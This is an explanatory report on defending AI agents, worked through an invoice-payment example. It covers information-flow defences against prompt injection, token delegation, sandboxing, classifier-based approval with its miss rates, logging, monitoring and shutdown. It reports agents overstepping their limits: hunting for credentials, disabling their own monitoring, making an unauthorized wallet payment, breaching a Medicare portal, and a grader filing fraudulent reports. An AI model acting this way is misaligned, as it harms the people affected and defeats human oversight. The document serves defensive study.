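Both papers propose defences that compete with CaMeL, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL for speed. *ToolFence* also used the same model as both planner and quarantined model, although a smaller quarantined model would cost less. Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES either. It makes one tool call at a time, and every question to the quarantined model adds a round.

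For 400 invoices a month, the extra 154 seconds per invoice on Gemini would add up to about 17 hours, which the company could spread over several nights. The extra input would come to some 46 million tokens and cost €46 at €1 per million, a small price for protecting payments. But for a customer waiting for an answer, a delay of two and a half minutes could make the service useless.

The invoice company could avoid most of this cost, because its planner would write almost the same program for every ordinary invoice. Staff could review one good version and reuse it. The result would be close to a fixed workflow, with a model needed only to read the invoices. Invoices that the program doesn't cover would still need a planner or a person.

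### What the guarantee assumes

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly into something an outsider can observe. This property doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent asks the bank for credit only when the company is short of cash, the request reveals the shortage even though it contains no secret figure. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost any action an outsider can observe once the agent has read something secret, which is too restrictive for most work.

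FIDES also assumes that the user's request, the models, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A company that loads a tool description from an unknown MCP server breaks this assumption before the agent starts. Neither design stops malicious code inside a tool, which can copy data without the interpreter detecting it.

Even a tool that isn't malicious can return outside text that nobody has labelled. Hou and colleagues cite a real flaw in an MCP server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software on groups of computers. The server returned log entries to the model, and text in those entries could influence a later tool call. If the company had labelled all the server's output as trusted because it runs the server itself, the checks would have allowed that call.

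Even when all the assumptions hold, altered data can make a correct plan produce the wrong result. If the quarantined model summarises a mismatched invoice for the finance staff, hidden text could add a false confirmation of the new account to the summary. The policy would not block the summary, because it allows messages to staff. If a clerk then changed the supplier record, the payment policy would approve the thief's account, because the account details would now come from that record. The harness should therefore show staff that such a summary is based on an outsider's email.

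Attacks are harder to stop when a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The file specifies the account, so an attacker who edits it can redirect the money even though the agent does what the user asked. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independently built systems leave this case unsolved, and CaMeL's developers exclude it from the attacks they claim to stop. The invoice company avoids the problem only because it keeps the correct account in a separate record. It has no such record for a new supplier, so a person must verify the account before payment.

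### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the security policies. This makes Willison nervous, because he still finds access rules hard to get right after two decades of work on application security.

The policy for one payment tool is manageable because the finance staff already know the rules, and a programmer can turn them into code and test them on old invoices. But an omission, such as forgetting to add up the payments for an invoice before checking the €10,000 limit, can be costly. A general assistant with a hundred tools would need many more rules, and its users would probably approve so many exceptions that the rules gave little protection.

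A model can write the policy instead. Progent generates a policy from the user's request, checks every call against it and updates it after each successful call. This saves work, but a mistake by the model becomes part of the defence. *CapLite*, a defence for small models that was compared with Progent and others, doesn't have the model write any of the security rules.

### Work that does not fit

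These designs work best when the user's request determines the steps. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks required the agent to choose its tool calls based on what it read, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocked most of these tasks by design.

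A planner can try to get around the restriction. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a planner that, in the CaMeL tests without policies, received such a task and wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could select the action. The planner had not read the file, but an attacker who controlled it could still direct the agent, so keeping the models separate gave no protection.

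Exploratory work has the same problem. A programmer who asks an agent to find out why a test fails can't say beforehand which files it will need, and the next step may depend on what each file contains. An assistant told to complete everything on a to-do list has to take instructions from the list. Such agents need either a trusted source for those instructions or limits on the damage they can do.

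### Replies and implementations since CaMeL

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers the design suitable for companies that can't retrain their models but need control they can verify. It criticises the choice of Python, because even the restricted version has features that make a program hard to analyse before it runs. It suggests FlowCaml as an alternative, a programming language that checks the flow of information before a program runs. Such a check could reject a faulty plan before the agent starts to carry it out.

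*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that exchange messages. It found that developers first had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because CaMeL's planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its structure. Developers need to document the formats only once for each set of tools, but connecting a new MCP server adds more work.

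Others have applied information-flow control to agents that do open-ended work. *Flowsh* (2026) builds it into a shell, the program through which a coding agent runs commands, and the SPIDES system applies it to agents that use a web browser.

Anthropic has relied more on models that resist injection and on automatic checks. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans. This mode approves or blocks actions without asking the user. Willison reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts in 72 scenarios against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

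Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious package whose installation looks like a normal part of the job, and he prefers to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm. CaMeL wouldn't catch that package either if its policy allowed the installation. A coding agent needs auto mode's flexibility more than the invoice agent does, because the company can specify in advance almost everything a correct payment requires.

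## Identity, permissions and isolation

A payment policy protects the company only if every route to the bank goes through it. If the agent had a clerk's banking password, a malicious package on the same computer could use it to log in to the bank directly and bypass the policy. The company must also limit what the agent can log in to, what each login permits, and which files and networks the agent's programs can reach.

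### Whose authority the agent uses

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. Delegation lets one party use some of another's rights. Suppose Maria, a clerk who may pay invoices of up to €10,000, asks the invoice agent to pay the furniture supplier. The bank should be able to confirm that the request comes from the invoice agent, that the agent is acting for Maria, and that Maria may make this payment.

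The quickest setup is for Maria to give the agent her password. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, people often do this with personal and work accounts. The bank then can't tell Maria from the agent, and its records show Maria making payments she may never have seen. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

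Companies can already do much of this with existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets one program use part of a person's access to another program. Consumers' agents are harder to identify because an online shop doesn't manage them, and if a customer gives an agent their password, the shop may not notice that the agent is using it. NIST says work on login methods for such agents is at an early stage.

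The invoice agent often starts work when an email arrives, without Maria's involvement. It then has to act under its own identity, with rights that the finance department has granted it. The supplier who sent the email has no authority over the company's payments. An agent may also act for several people within one task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out, so each request should include a record of whose authority the agent is using.

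### One payment from Maria to the bank

Programs usually prove their rights with a token, a piece of data that a trusted service issues and often signs. Maria's payment could work as follows:

1. Maria signs in to the company's identity provider, the service that manages its logins, and asks the agent to pay invoice 2026-1187.
2. The harness proves its own identity to the same service, using a short-lived credential that it received when it started.
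3. The identity provider checks that Maria may pay invoices and that the agent may act for her. It then issues a token for this task.
4. The model requests the payment. The harness checks the request and sends it to the payment server with the token.
5. The payment server checks the token's signature, issuer, intended recipient, expiry time and limits.
6. The payment server exchanges the token for a second one, which only the bank accepts. The bank has agreed beforehand to trust the company's identity provider.
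7. The bank checks the second token, schedules €6,000 and records the names of both Maria and the agent.

In simplified form, the first token might contain:

```
{
  "iss":   "company-login",              # who issued it
  "sub":   "maria",                      # whose authority it carries
  "act":   {"sub": "invoice-agent"},     # who is using it
  "aud":   "payment-server",             # who may accept it
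  "scope": "schedule_payment",           # what it permits
  "authorization_details": [
    {"type": "payment", "invoice": "2026-1187", "max_eur": 6000}
  ],
  "exp":   "10:05"                       # when it expires
}
```

A traditional token might contain only the scope, which would let the agent schedule any payment Maria could. The details below the scope limit this token to one invoice and one amount. NIST mentions an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a program request permission this specific.

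The second token should be at least as narrow as the first. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, argues that people must be able to delegate quickly and to share only some of their permissions. If either is difficult, they tend to hand over everything. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a design for longer chains, in which one agent passes work to another. Each handover adds a signed record of who authorized whom, when, and for what, and can only reduce permissions, not expand them. Whoever receives the final request can check the whole chain without contacting a central registry.

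Checking a token offline is fast, but it can't detect that Maria lost her payment rights a minute ago. The payment server could check every token with the identity provider, which makes revocation immediate but adds a delay and stops all payments when the provider is down. As a compromise, most systems issue tokens that last a few minutes. To cut Maria off, the identity provider stops issuing new ones, and any existing token soon expires. A long task needs a way to renew its tokens, often a longer-lived "refresh token", which the company must protect more carefully and be able to cancel.

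A thief can also copy a token. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties a token to a private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. But it doesn't help if a prompt injection leads the agent to send a harmful request, since the agent has the key.

### The confused deputy

A program is a confused deputy when a user with fewer rights gets it to use its extra rights for them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after a case involving a compiler. The compiler could write to a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics. The folder also held the company's billing file. A user who couldn't write there told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

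The invoice agent can make the same mistake. Suppose it holds one payment key for the whole company, and a trainee who may read invoices but not pay them asks it to pay one. The key is valid, so the payment system makes the payment. If the agent instead had to get a token on the trainee's behalf, the identity provider would not issue one.

Delegation works less well against prompt injection. If Maria starts the run and hidden text in an email takes over the model, the agent's token still carries Maria's authority. A token for any payment up to €10,000 would let the attacker choose the invoice and the amount. Restricting the token to invoice 2026-1187 would prevent this, so narrow limits matter even when the requester is entitled to pay.

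Shared and long-lived keys make both cases worse. NIST notes that an API key, a fixed password for a program, doesn't prove who is using it and often gives access to everything a service offers. Programs and people also leave these keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. If five agents share one key, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment, and the company can't cut off one without stopping the other four. If a key lasts a year, a thief who steals it can use it for up to a year.

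An agent may find credentials that nobody meant to give it. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found on the user's machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's internal log, where an agent hit a login error and started searching settings files for other tokens. Deleting old credentials is therefore as important as limiting what new ones can access.

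### NIST's work and the protocol's new rules

NIST has not yet published a standard for agent identity. In February it asked for comments on a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and it based the August post on the replies and on talks with industry. The post mainly argues that companies are repeating old mistakes by sharing passwords, using permanent keys, granting broad access and relying too much on human approval. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a second post published on 27 October, covers principles for designing these systems.

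Between the two posts, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens for single sign-on and for access between programs. The guidelines are for government agencies and cloud providers, but an invoice agent's tokens need the same protection.

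The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adds a defense against "mix-up" attacks. An agent may use a dozen MCP servers, which may rely on different authorization servers, the services that issue tokens. In a mix-up attack, a malicious service causes the client to mistake one authorization server for another and send a login code or token to the wrong one. The revision requires the client to check a field named "iss", which identifies the authorization server, and to stop if it doesn't match the intended server.

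McCaffrey (2026), one of the protocol's core maintainers, writes in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that this check prevents an entire class of mix-up attacks. The protection is not yet complete because some authorization servers don't send the field. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, clients will be expected to reject responses without it only in a future version.

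The revision also requires a client to tie its registration details to the authorization server that issued them. If a tool moves to another authorization server, the client must register again and can't present its old credentials to a service that might belong to someone else. Another rule clarifies how permissions add up when an agent requests more of them, such as when it starts with read access and later asks for the right to pay.

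With an extension called Enterprise Managed Authorization, companies can also use their own identity provider to control who may use which MCP servers. When an employee leaves, the company can withdraw their access in one place. None of these rules limits what an agent does with a valid token.

Many MCP servers have used much simpler methods than OAuth. In 2025, the security company Astrix examined about 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88% needed credentials, 53% used long-lived keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. The issuer check is specific to OAuth, so it would not have applied to most of these servers. These figures describe public code from before the revision, and companies' own servers may be better or worse.

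### What a sandbox stops and what it lets through

Tokens limit what other systems will accept from the agent, while a sandbox limits what the agent's programs can reach. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that safety depends on fixed limits on files, networks and where code runs, and that prompts and the model's own safeguards are not enough.

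The operating system enforces the limits. When a program tries to open a file outside the permitted folders, the operating system refuses, however the model came to run that program. Four kinds of limit are common:

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| File limits | Reading keys or changing settings elsewhere on the computer | Reading or altering anything in the permitted folders |
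| Network allowlist | Contacting a host that isn't on the list | Sending data through a host that is on the list |
| Disposable machine | Malicious code surviving into the next task | Damage during the task, and harmful files that somebody keeps |
| Credential proxy | Theft of the key itself | Harmful requests that the proxy accepts |

The invoice agent's PDF library is a good candidate for a sandbox because it opens files from strangers. The harness can run it on a fresh virtual machine with one attachment, no network and no keys, then take the extracted text and delete the machine. If a malicious PDF takes over the library, it can't steal anything except the invoice it came with. It can still return false text, so the checks against the purchase order are still needed.

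The network allowlist is the easiest of the four to overestimate, because it names hosts, and the same host may serve both the company and a thief. If the sandbox can reach a file-sharing site, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could upload the supplier list to the thief's account on that site. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any sandbox with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. According to InfoQ, Anthropic revised its own designs after failures along permitted network routes. A stricter filter could allow only particular accounts or types of request, but somebody has to write a rule for each service.

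A sandbox may also cover only part of what an agent uses. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs, but file-editing tools, MCP servers and the user's own automated scripts run outside it. To restrict those too, the user has to put the whole program in a container or a virtual machine.

A credential proxy keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests, as in Anthropic's hosted agents. Anthropic considered giving the agent narrower tokens instead, but argues that this relies on an assumption about what the model can't do with a limited token, and that the assumption weakens as models improve. The proxy can become a confused deputy, so it needs the same limits on account, amount and invoice as the token.

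### Why approval prompts wear out

A person can catch a harmful request that every fixed rule allows, but only if they read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post put the figure at 93%. The high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so tiredness or habit explains only part of the failure. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

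Sandboxing reduces permission prompts, since nobody needs to approve a command that can't leave a safe area. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. At that rate, someone who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight. Judging by the experiment, this would help people notice more, but it wouldn't make them reliable reviewers.

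The content of an approval prompt also affects how people respond. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans. The invoice company could therefore show a manager the whole payment, with the invoice and the order, instead of asking about each tool call.

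Attackers can also exploit the prompts shown to users. NIST compares these prompts to the login notifications that thieves send repeatedly until somebody taps "allow". A tool could also use a prompt to ask for a password, though the protocol warns developers against this. A user who has already approved many harmless requests may well type it in.

### An automatic approver and its two error rates

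Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, introduced in March 2026, in which a second model, used as a classifier, decides whether an action may run. Reading files and editing the current project don't need its approval, but other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, do.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because they may contain injected text. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

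A classifier can block a safe action or allow a dangerous one. Anthropic tested how often safe actions were blocked, using 10,000 real tool calls by its staff. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the calls, and both checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%. At the 0.4% rate, a session with 200 such calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. A wrong block usually requires only another attempt.

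The rate of missed dangers depends on the test:

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Share the classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which an agent went too far | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | 7% |

The first row is the most realistic, but it rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the work's shared history. It is also uncertain what the user approved when one agent delegates to another, because the first agent's instructions reach the second as if they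 came from a user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over.

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little in the experiment with testers. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those. The comparison may be unfair to careful reviewers, and Anthropic calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action.

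Two other results are weaker evidence for auto mode than they look. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In the injection test where no attack succeeded with auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, which is less than one success in 720 attempts, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

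### What tighter limits cost

Every limit on an agent blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Townsend's *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (2026) describes security chiefs facing the same trade-off across whole companies.

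Users remove limits that get in their way. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let every command run without asking, and another 43% had rules almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The best argument for auto mode is that a looser design people keep on protects more than a strict one they switch off. While auto mode is running, it ignores the broadest of these rules.

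Broad permissions, however, increase the damage from every kind of failure, including unintentional errors. At Anthropic, an employee asked an agent for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The classifier blocked the attempt. If the role had been assigned, anyone who later took over that access could have controlled the whole account.

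If the invoice company's agent pays 400 invoices a month averaging €3,000 each, it pays about €60,000 on a typical working day. A daily cap of €60,000 would delay legitimate payments on many days. A €120,000 cap would rarely delay them, but it would double the amount the company could lose in a day to a stolen token or a faulty agent. The company could set the cap at €80,000 and let a manager raise it for one day when a large batch is due. The cap would return to €80,000 automatically at midnight.

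## Logging, monitoring, shutdown and recovery

A daily cap limits what the invoice company can lose, but someone still has to notice a wrong payment, find out why the agent made it and stop the agent before it makes another. That work depends on records the harness writes during each run.

### What a log has to contain

An audit log is a record of events that lets someone reconstruct a run afterwards. The bank's records show only the amount, the account, the time and who made the request. To find the cause of a wrong payment, an investigator also needs:

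- the versions of the model, standing instructions, tools and skills
- every input, with its origin
- every tool call and its result, including calls the harness refused
- the identity behind each call, and whose authority it carried
- each approval, with what the approver saw

For the furniture invoice, a short log might look like this:

```
run 8817    4 December 2026    harness 4.2
model         invoice-model 3.2, SHA-256 9f2c...
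instructions  version 12, SHA-256 e05b...
tools         approved set 7, SHA-256 1ac4...

09:14:02  input   email 88301, from outside the company, SHA-256 5be1...
09:14:05  call_1  read_attachment(88301)   -> invoice 2026-1187, €6,000
09:14:08  call_2  get_order("PO-2231")     -> 40 chairs, €6,000
09:14:11  call_3  get_supplier("S-0412")   -> account ending 3391
09:14:14  call_4  schedule_payment("S-0412", "2026-1187", 6000)
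                  identity: invoice-agent, acting for maria
                  approval: not required, total under €10,000

-> scheduled, payment P-5521
09:14:17  end     note filed
```

If the money went to the wrong account, an investigator could use the log to narrow down the cause. A false account number in the result of call_3 points to a corrupted supplier record, while a supplier number that doesn't match the invoice points to a misreading. If the saved email contains text addressed to the agent, prompt injection is the likely cause. The log won't always reveal the cause, because the same input can produce different outputs. If the same model is still available, the investigator can repeat the run 20 times to see how often the error recurs.

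OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for naming such fields in generative AI systems, for example "gen_ai.request.model" and "gen_ai.tool.name". A company that follows them can send logs from several harnesses to one monitoring program. The company would add its own fields for business facts, such as which manager approved a payment.

The agent must not be able to change its own log. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI has disclosed cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The harness should therefore write the log to a system that the agent's credentials can't alter. It can also link the entries, so that each hash covers the hash before it:

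```
h_i = hash(entry_i + h_(i−1))
```

Changing one entry then changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to another system.

### The privacy cost of full logs

If the text of one run takes 50 kilobytes, 400 runs a month take 20 megabytes, which costs little to store. But a full log is a second copy of the mailbox, including account numbers, prices, disputes and staff names, so a thief who steals the log doesn't need to break into the mailbox. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, software should leave out the text of prompts and answers unless the user chooses to record it.

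The company could keep the full text for a limited time, let only two or three people read it, and then keep just the calls, origins and hashes. A hash can still confirm that an email in the archive is the one the agent read. The log should never contain passwords or tokens.

Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. OpenAI discovered one unauthorized payment by an agent about three months after it happened. A company that deletes everything after 30 days could not discover a payment that late. For payments, six months or a year seems more sensible.

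### Three ways to monitor actions

Injection detectors check what the agent reads, while an action monitor checks what it does. The simplest monitors are fixed rules, such as raising an alarm when the agent pays a supplier whose account changed in the last 30 days, or when it opens more than five supplier records in one run. Rules are fast and easy to check, but they catch only what someone anticipated.

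Other monitors look for unusual sequences. From old logs, software can estimate how often each call follows each other call, then add up how surprising the steps of a new run are:

```
surprise = −Σ log2 P(call_i | call_(i−1))
```

If a payment follows a supplier lookup half the time, that step adds 1 bit to the run's score. If a payment comes straight after reading an attachment in only one case in 1,000, it adds about 10 bits. Longer runs score higher, so the alarm threshold has to rise with length. The main drawback is that correct work on an unusual invoice, such as searching the mailbox for damaged chairs, would score high on this monitor too. A new model may also do correct work in a different order and set off alarms for weeks.

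A second model can review the run against a policy written in ordinary language. It might detect that the agent told a clerk a supplier had confirmed a new account, although the log contains no confirmation. However, text that misled the agent can also mislead the reviewer. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a run in which an OpenAI model bypassed a government website's access controls. The model grading that run did not consistently flag the behaviour, and marked some of the answers correct. In another case, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings.

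Reviewing each action before it happens delays the run, but reviewing it afterwards may be too late to prevent harm. The invoice agent schedules payments for the due date, so a slow, careful review can usually finish before any money is sent.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad runs but wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In a million runs:

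```
bad runs        100    flagged:      100 × 0.90  =     90
good runs   999,900    flagged:  999,900 × 0.01  =  9,999

share of alarms that are real:  90 / 10,089  ≈  0.9%
```

The monitor catches nine bad runs out of ten, but fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real because bad runs are rare. For the same reason, most warnings from backdoor scans of a model registry would be about clean models.

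Even a monitor that caught every bad run would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. A second check on the flagged runs is a more realistic way to get close to half. If it also catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, 81 bad runs and about 100 good ones remain flagged. About 45% of the final alarms would then be real, but the second check would miss nine bad runs that the first monitor had caught. The gain would probably be smaller if both checks used the same model.

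Whether it is acceptable for only 0.9% of alarms to be real depends on how much work it takes to check them. At 400 invoices a month, the company would get about four alarms a month and a bad run about once every two years. If a clerk needs five minutes to check each alarm, finding one bad run takes a little over nine hours. The work is worthwhile if a bad run can cost €6,000. A payment processor with a million runs a month would get more than 10,000 alarms a month and would need a large team to check them all.

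### Stopping an agent

Stopping the loop prevents new tool requests, but a script the agent started can continue, another agent may still be working on a task it received, and scheduled payments remain scheduled. The company must therefore also be able to shut down the sandbox, hold payments that haven't gone out, and block the agent's credentials at the payment system, where the block works no matter which program sends the request.

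People are often too slow to stop a failing agent by hand. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide to defending against attackers who use automated tools, cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025 to move beyond the first system they reached. It advises organisations to decide in advance which steps happen automatically, such as revoking credentials, and who may act without waiting for approval. This advice applies equally well to a failing agent.

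The invoice company's plan might be:

| Event | Automatic response | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor flags one payment | Hold that payment | A clerk |
| The agent requests a forbidden action three times in a run | Pause the run and save its state | A technician |
| A component's hash is wrong, or the log has a gap | Stop all runs and block the agent's credentials | A technician and the finance manager together |

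The responses become more disruptive as the danger increases because most alarms will be false. Holding a payment for an hour does almost no harm, but stopping every run could make dozens of payments late. Automatic steps should also be reversible. Deleting the sandbox would destroy evidence, so the system should save a copy first.

A shutdown can interrupt a run after the agent schedules a payment but before it records the payment. Checkpoints and payment requests that are safe to repeat let staff finish or cancel the run without paying twice. The company should practise shutdown and recovery, preferably on an ordinary working day, because an untested block on the agent's access may miss one of its tokens.

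### The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, from preparation to public reporting. They wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the practices focus on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. An invoice agent poses a much smaller risk, but the same stages apply to it.

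| Stage | Practices | What the invoice company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Limit the agent's network access and rehearse a shutdown |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Validating and securing the monitors | Send a harmless test case through the system and see whether the alarm goes off |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Mitigation and shutdown | Copy the log, then block the credentials |
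| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before restarting | Close the gap and restart with a low payment cap |
| Report | 8. Coordination with affected parties<br>9. Notice to government<br>10. Public information | Phone the suppliers concerned and tell the authorities |

Much of the preparation is ordinary security practice, such as least privilege, single-use machines and a network allowlist with a monitored gateway. Other advice is specific to agents. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, and should pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They should also write a control policy that links defined scenarios to automatic responses, like the table of shutdown steps above. When they use AI systems to test the controls, they must ensure that actions outside the test's scope cannot harm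 critical systems.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the invoice agent tries to split a €14,000 payment and the harness blocks the attempt, the company loses nothing, but it learns that only the harness prevented the split. Near-misses probably happen more often than incidents, so they give a company more to learn from.

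Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices call for developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But nearly all of the advice is for whoever runs the agent, and because the practices are voluntary, they give nobody else a right to be warned. The agencies distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a system is the target. An organisation that somebody else's agent breaks into has only a cybersecurity incident, and may not know that an agent was involved until the developer contacts it.

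Hengesbaugh (2026) says in *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's opinion column, that few organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents, and recommends a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI as a starting point.

### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI has published the most detailed public record of such incidents. After its agents hacked the model registry Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first cases disclosed under a new framework in September. By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, the earliest from January and most from May or June. OpenAI often discovered incidents months after they happened.

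In a case from 26 June that is close to the invoice agent's work, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made an unauthorized payment to complete a task. In its written reasoning, it questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. A rule that only approved accounts may fund a payment would have blocked it, regardless of the model's reasoning.

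Automated grading may have encouraged such behaviour. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic.

The 19 reports are an incomplete count. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) covers notices that OpenAI had sent by 26 September, though one incident can affect several organisations. MacDonald (2026) reports in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that Reuters revealed how agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. The 19 reports also do not show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than those of companies that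 publish less.

### The Medicare portal breach

The best-documented case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, to research government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures. It then got into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

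Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament. These dates are in Australian time, which is why some accounts date the breach to 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
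| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach, nine days after the email |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

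OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. The first delay is easier to understand because OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, and at that scale a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of good runs would produce tens of millions of false alarms. OpenAI chose to delay the report. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian, relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

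The first notice was inaccurate despite the delay. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement, which Gibson (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them. An early warning that said "we don't yet know whether it took credentials" would have been more useful.

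The statement covers three other Australian bodies. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a public tool returned configuration data and logs to the model. Agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria. At the national health and welfare institute, agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. OpenAI says agents did not access individual records at any of the three.

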